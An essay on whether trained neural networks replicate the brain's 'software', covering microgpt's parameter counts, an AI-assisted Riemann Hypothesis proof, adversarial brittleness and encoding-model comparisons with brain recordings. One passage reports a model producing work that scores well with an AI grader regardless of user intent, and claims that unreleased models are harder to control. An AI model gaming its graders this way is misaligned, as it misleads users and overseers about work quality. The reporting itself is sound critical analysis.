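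*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, contains everything needed to train and run a small language model in 200 lines of Python. The model is trained on 32,000 first names to predict each letter from the ones before. At the start, its predictions are as uncertain as a random choice among 27 symbols: the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. After about a minute of training on a laptop, they are as uncertain as a random choice among 11, and the model can generate plausible names such as "karia".

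The model has 4,192 parameters. The number depends on four settings: the number of layers L, the width d (how many numbers represent each symbol), the vocabulary size V and the maximum text length T.

parameters = 12Ld² + (2V + T)d

In microgpt, L is 1, d is 16, V is 27 and T is 16, which gives 3,072 + 1,120 = 4,192 parameters. Karpathy says that large models have more than 100 layers, widths of over 10,000 and vocabularies of about 100,000. By the same formula, a model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 would have roughly 122 billion parameters. The program could describe this network, which is 29 million times larger, without any extra lines, but it is far too slow to train it.

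Karpathy's more practical programs are also short. One of them, nanoGPT, has about 600 lines of code (Willison, 2023, *nanoGPT*). According to its documentation, it can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in about four days on eight GPUs. The model has about 200,000 learned parameters for every line of code. A later program, nanochat, has around 8,000 lines and adds the training needed for conversation and a web page to chat on. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that about $100 of rented computing is enough to train a model that can hold a conversation.

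Kurzweil estimated that the brain's initial design would take about a million lines of code. A simple chatbot needs less than a hundredth of that, so he was right that a short program can produce a much longer result.

### What the short program leaves out

Karpathy writes that everything beyond his 200 lines is "just efficiency". This reasonably describes the algorithm, but most of the cost and much of the skill go into the other things a large model needs.

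| | microgpt | Large commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 32,000 names | Trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), filtered for quality |
| Text used in each training step | One name | Millions of tokens |
| Computing | A laptop for about a minute | Thousands of GPUs for months |
| Settings | A few, chosen by hand | Many, which engineers tune in smaller experiments first |
| Human feedback | None | Curated conversations and scored answers |

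The last row matters because a model trained only on web pages continues documents instead of answering questions. To turn it into a chatbot, engineers train it further on example conversations and then with reinforcement learning, in which people, other models or algorithms score its answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The text contributes far more information than the program does. An upper limit on the algorithmic complexity of the trained weights looks much like the one for a brain:

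K(weights) ≤ program + text + feedback + random starting values + c

One trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 take up about 2 terabytes at 17 bits each, while 122 billion parameters take up only 244 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The text therefore contains more than enough information to account for the weights, and people wrote most of it. Kurzweil expected engineers to get the software of intelligence by studying how brains work, but they have mostly trained networks on what people produce instead.

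People also learn from far less language than these models do. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 220 million, thousands of times fewer than a model trained on a trillion words. Inborn structure, a better learning rule or information from the other senses could explain the difference. Whatever the explanation, language models are poor evidence that a network could learn as much as a child does from the same experience.

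### What the largest models can do

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The following day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it, not an easier claim. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that also found no errors.

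But mathematicians don't yet understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved hours after the announcement, and its president said assessment takes time. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The model's share of the credit is harder to check than the proof, because the main account comes from an Anthropic employee.

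The same generation of models can be surprisingly poor at easier tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT still invents sources, misreads ambiguous questions and forgets instructions in long conversations. These are opinions rather than controlled tests, but both reviewers agree that the models' judgement is less reliable than their mathematics.

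### Was the software problem real?

Allen and Greaves claimed that software with human abilities would require a prior scientific understanding of human cognition. That now looks false for research mathematics. Engineers trained Claude without such an understanding, and it helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The claim could still hold for the full range of human abilities, since current systems lack some of them, but it is much less plausible than in 2011.

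Lanier's position is harder to refute because he allowed for "unforeseen intellectual achievements". The design of modern language models and the discovery that they improve with scale could both count as such achievements. But his more specific doubts look weaker. He thought people's methods worked worse as programs grew, but a language model has now helped to produce 17 million lines of code that compile without errors.

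Formal proof is a favourable case for machine learning, though, because the checker shows exactly whether each step is valid, and a model can try again until a step passes. Most large programs have no complete specification to check against. Unlike a proof, an operating system also has to keep working as people change the hardware and other software around it.

Kurzweil was right that people could specify a method and let training supply the detail, but detailed models of brain regions contributed little to this success.

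### Are trained networks less brittle?

Kurzweil also claimed that self-organising methods avoid the brittleness of programmed logic. Trained networks do cope well with random faults, but a deliberately chosen disturbance can do much more damage.

Suppose a very simple image classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and says "cat" if the total is above zero. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Let every weight have the same size w, though some are positive and others negative, and let someone change every input by a tiny amount ε. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by

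εw × √150,528 ≈ 388εw

If each change instead goes in whichever direction lowers the total, nothing cancels, and the total falls by 150,528εw. That is 388 times the effect of the random disturbance, though each pixel changes by the same amount. Deep networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in a similar enough way for the trick to work. Researchers call the resulting pictures adversarial examples, and some look unchanged to a person.

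*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) cites an experiment in which adversarial images also fooled people who had little time to look. Still, a network is brittle in a way that people are not if it changes its answer when a person looking carefully sees no difference in the image.

Networks handle unfamiliar pictures better than they used to. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that the best networks could match people at recognising many kinds of distorted image. The networks still got different images wrong than people did, which suggests that they reached similar scores in a different way.

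Apple researchers reported in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) that adding an irrelevant clause to a school mathematics problem made language models much more likely to get it wrong. Engadget describes tests in which 18 models became less reliable as the input grew longer, even on simple tasks. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the results show that this kind of brittleness is possible, but not how common it still is.

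Training can also make a system good at the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning rewards a high score, even where the score differs from what people want. Mowshowitz complains that Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it matches the user's intent. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports claims by OpenAI and Anthropic employees that some unreleased models are more capable in mathematics and science but harder to control. A programmer who writes explicit rules can also specify the wrong goal, but can read the rules to find out why the program misbehaved, whereas nobody can read billions of weights in the same way.

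Learned systems are therefore brittle in a different way. A language model's failures are less abrupt than those of the programs Lanier complained about, and often harder to notice. It rarely stops because of one small mistake, but it may invent a reference in the same confident tone it uses for a real one.

The Riemann proof shows that the brittleness of ordinary programs can be useful. A flexible program produced the proof, but people can trust it because a Lean checker, which is a rigid program, rejects any step that is only nearly right. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Associated Press that the computer is "way pickier than I am".

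### How an encoding model works

A network can perform like a person without working like one. To find out whether the two have anything in common inside, researchers often build an encoding model, which tries to predict brain activity from a network's activity:

1. Present the same pictures or sentences to the network and to a person or monkey, and record both.
2. Using part of the data, find the weighted sum of the network's activities that best predicts the recordings.
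3. Use the same weights to predict the rest of the recordings.
4. Measure how closely the predictions match.

If y lists one neuron's responses, and each row of X lists the network's activities for one picture, a common method chooses the weights b that minimise

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The network itself stays fixed, so a good prediction means a fairly simple formula can extract the relevant information from its activity.

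Even a perfect model could not predict every recording exactly, because a neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and the equipment adds noise of its own. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could expect, given this variation. If the repeatable part of the response has variance S, the noise has variance N, and researchers average n repetitions, the highest possible correlation is

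√(S / (S + N/n))

When S and N are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 for a single presentation and 0.89 for an average of four. Researchers can estimate the ceiling from how well responses to one presentation predict responses to another.

Researchers usually divide a model's score by the ceiling. A correlation of 0.5 against a ceiling of 0.71 becomes about 0.7, which means the model accounts for about half of the variation that any model could predict. A model that reaches the ceiling may still differ from the brain in ways that the recordings are too noisy, or too few, to reveal.

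### Vision

Brain-Score is a collection of tests that rank networks by how well they match the parts of the primate brain that recognise objects. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) describes a competition that used 33 of these tests, based on recordings from four areas of the macaque visual cortex and on human behaviour. The paper's network set a record for predicting the responses of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area. Its training included adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, so making a network harder to fool may also make it more like a brain.

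*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) introduced CORnet-S, a network that passes its activity through the same layers several times, loosely imitating loops in the visual system. The selected results show how much the ranking depends on which tests are used. IT is the inferior temporal cortex, where many neurons respond to whole objects. The timing test compares when the network and the brain reach an answer.

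| Network | V4 | IT | Timing | Behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-S | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.382 | 0.471 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.412 |
| PNASNet Large | 0.644 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.351 | 0.396 |
| AlexNet | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.366 |

CORnet-S came first overall because of the timing test. The other networks process a picture in a single pass, so they scored zero because they have no time course to compare. Without that test, DenseNet-169 would have had a slightly higher average than CORnet-S.

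AlexNet, from 2012, classifies around 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and PNASNet classifies more than 80%. PNASNet's behaviour is also closer to people's, but it is hardly any better than AlexNet at predicting the activity of neurons.

### What can a high score prove?

The best-known critique of such comparisons is *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. They argue that a network can predict responses to a collection of photographs without using the same features as the brain, because many features of photographs vary together.

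Suppose a neuron responds only to an object's shape, and a unit in the network responds only to its texture. If shape and texture correlate at 0.8 across the photographs, the unit's responses will also correlate with the neuron's at 0.8, apart from noise. The unit will look like a good model of the neuron even though it responds to a different property. If experimenters then make pictures in which shape and texture vary independently, the correlation between the unit and the neuron will fall to zero.

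Bowers and colleagues therefore want modellers to use psychology's controlled experiments, which change one feature at a time. Networks have behaved unlike people in many of these experiments, for instance by relying more on texture and less on overall shape. The toolbox *MindSet* (2024) supplies material for running such experiments on networks.

Defenders of the networks can point to experiments that go beyond predicting responses to ordinary photographs. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) cites one in which researchers used a network to design pictures that would drive chosen neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. The pictures drove those neurons even though they looked nothing like normal photographs, which is hard to explain if the network had only learned features that happen to occur together in photographs. The same paper cites evidence that training a network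 to match recordings from a monkey's IT cortex made it behave more like people and resist adversarial examples better.

Another reply is that networks can be useful for studying the brain without being copies of it. If a network trained only to recognise objects develops a feature that brains also have, the demands of the task may explain why brains have it. MindSet cites a paper that argues for using networks in this way to ask "why" questions about the brain.

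These replies are good evidence that networks capture something real about the visual cortex, but they don't account for the failures in controlled experiments. A network can therefore be a useful model of some neurons and still be a poor model of human vision as a whole. This is also a reason for the higher standard in the title of the 2025 paper, which would require a model to match the brain's internal activity as well as its behaviour, to within the differences between individuals.

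### Do larger models match brains better?

Language models learn from text alone, yet they predict activity across many areas of the cortex while people listen or read. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) cites about ten studies with this result. In one of them, Martin Schrimpf's team reported in 2021 that the best models accounted for nearly all of the explainable variation in responses to sentences. But the noise ceiling determines how much variation counts as explainable, and it can be low for brain scans.

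If brains and language models both pick up the real structure of language, more capable models might resemble brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews mixed evidence for this. One study it describes found that each doubling of a model's size improved predictions of brain activity by about the same amount. Another found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed after controlling for model width.

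Width matters because a wider network gives the regression more numbers to work with. Even an untrained network with random weights will predict some brain activity, since its response still depends on which words it receives. To measure what training adds, researchers can compare each trained network with an untrained one of the same design. The effect is easiest to see with invented figures:

| | Small model | Large model |
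|---|---|---|
| Variation predicted by the untrained network | 10% | 18% |
| Variation predicted after training | 20% | 24% |
| Contribution of training | 10 points | 6 points |

The large model scores higher, but training contributed less to its score. The untrained network serves the same purpose here as the rewired control in connectome studies, and is just as necessary for interpreting the result.

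*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) tested six models on brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Models with 13 or 14 billion parameters were not consistently better at predicting the scans than models with about 7 billion. This is weak evidence against the logarithmic trend, because it covers only one doubling in model size, while there are almost seven doublings between the smallest GPT-2 and a model with 14 billion parameters.

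For vision, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title. The 2019 Brain-Score results fit that conclusion, since neural scores had levelled off while accuracy kept rising. The evidence for language is too mixed for an equally firm conclusion, but it gives no reason to expect that making a language model larger will eventually make it a model of a brain.

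### Performance without emulation

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests more directly whether resemblance to the brain matters for performance. The experimenters fine-tuned one version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, so that its activity no longer predicted brain scans well, and another to keep its resemblance to the brain. On scans of people reading *Harry Potter*, the first version's resemblance dropped significantly for six participants, but the two versions did not differ significantly in language modelling. A model can therefore predict words equally well when its activity is less brain-like. It might still do worse on other language tasks, so the result does not show that the resemblance is useless.

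A network can also resemble the brain without emulating it. For Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulation must move from one state to the next by the same rule as the brain. An encoding model tests whether a formula can translate a network's activity into a recording of brain activity, which is possible even if the two systems follow different rules. Brain scans make the test even easier to pass, because very different patterns of firing can produce the same scan.

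These networks also differ from brains in when they learn. The parameters of Karpathy's program stay fixed while it generates names, and a large model's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation. The model can use what someone said earlier only while those words remain in its input or in a separate store. A brain changes its synapses as it works, so a model that matched one person's responses today could fail to match them after she had learned something new.

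Encoding studies also use the same network for everyone who reads the same story and fit only the regression weights to each person. Even if those weights allowed perfect predictions of one woman's scans, the network itself would contain none of her memories.
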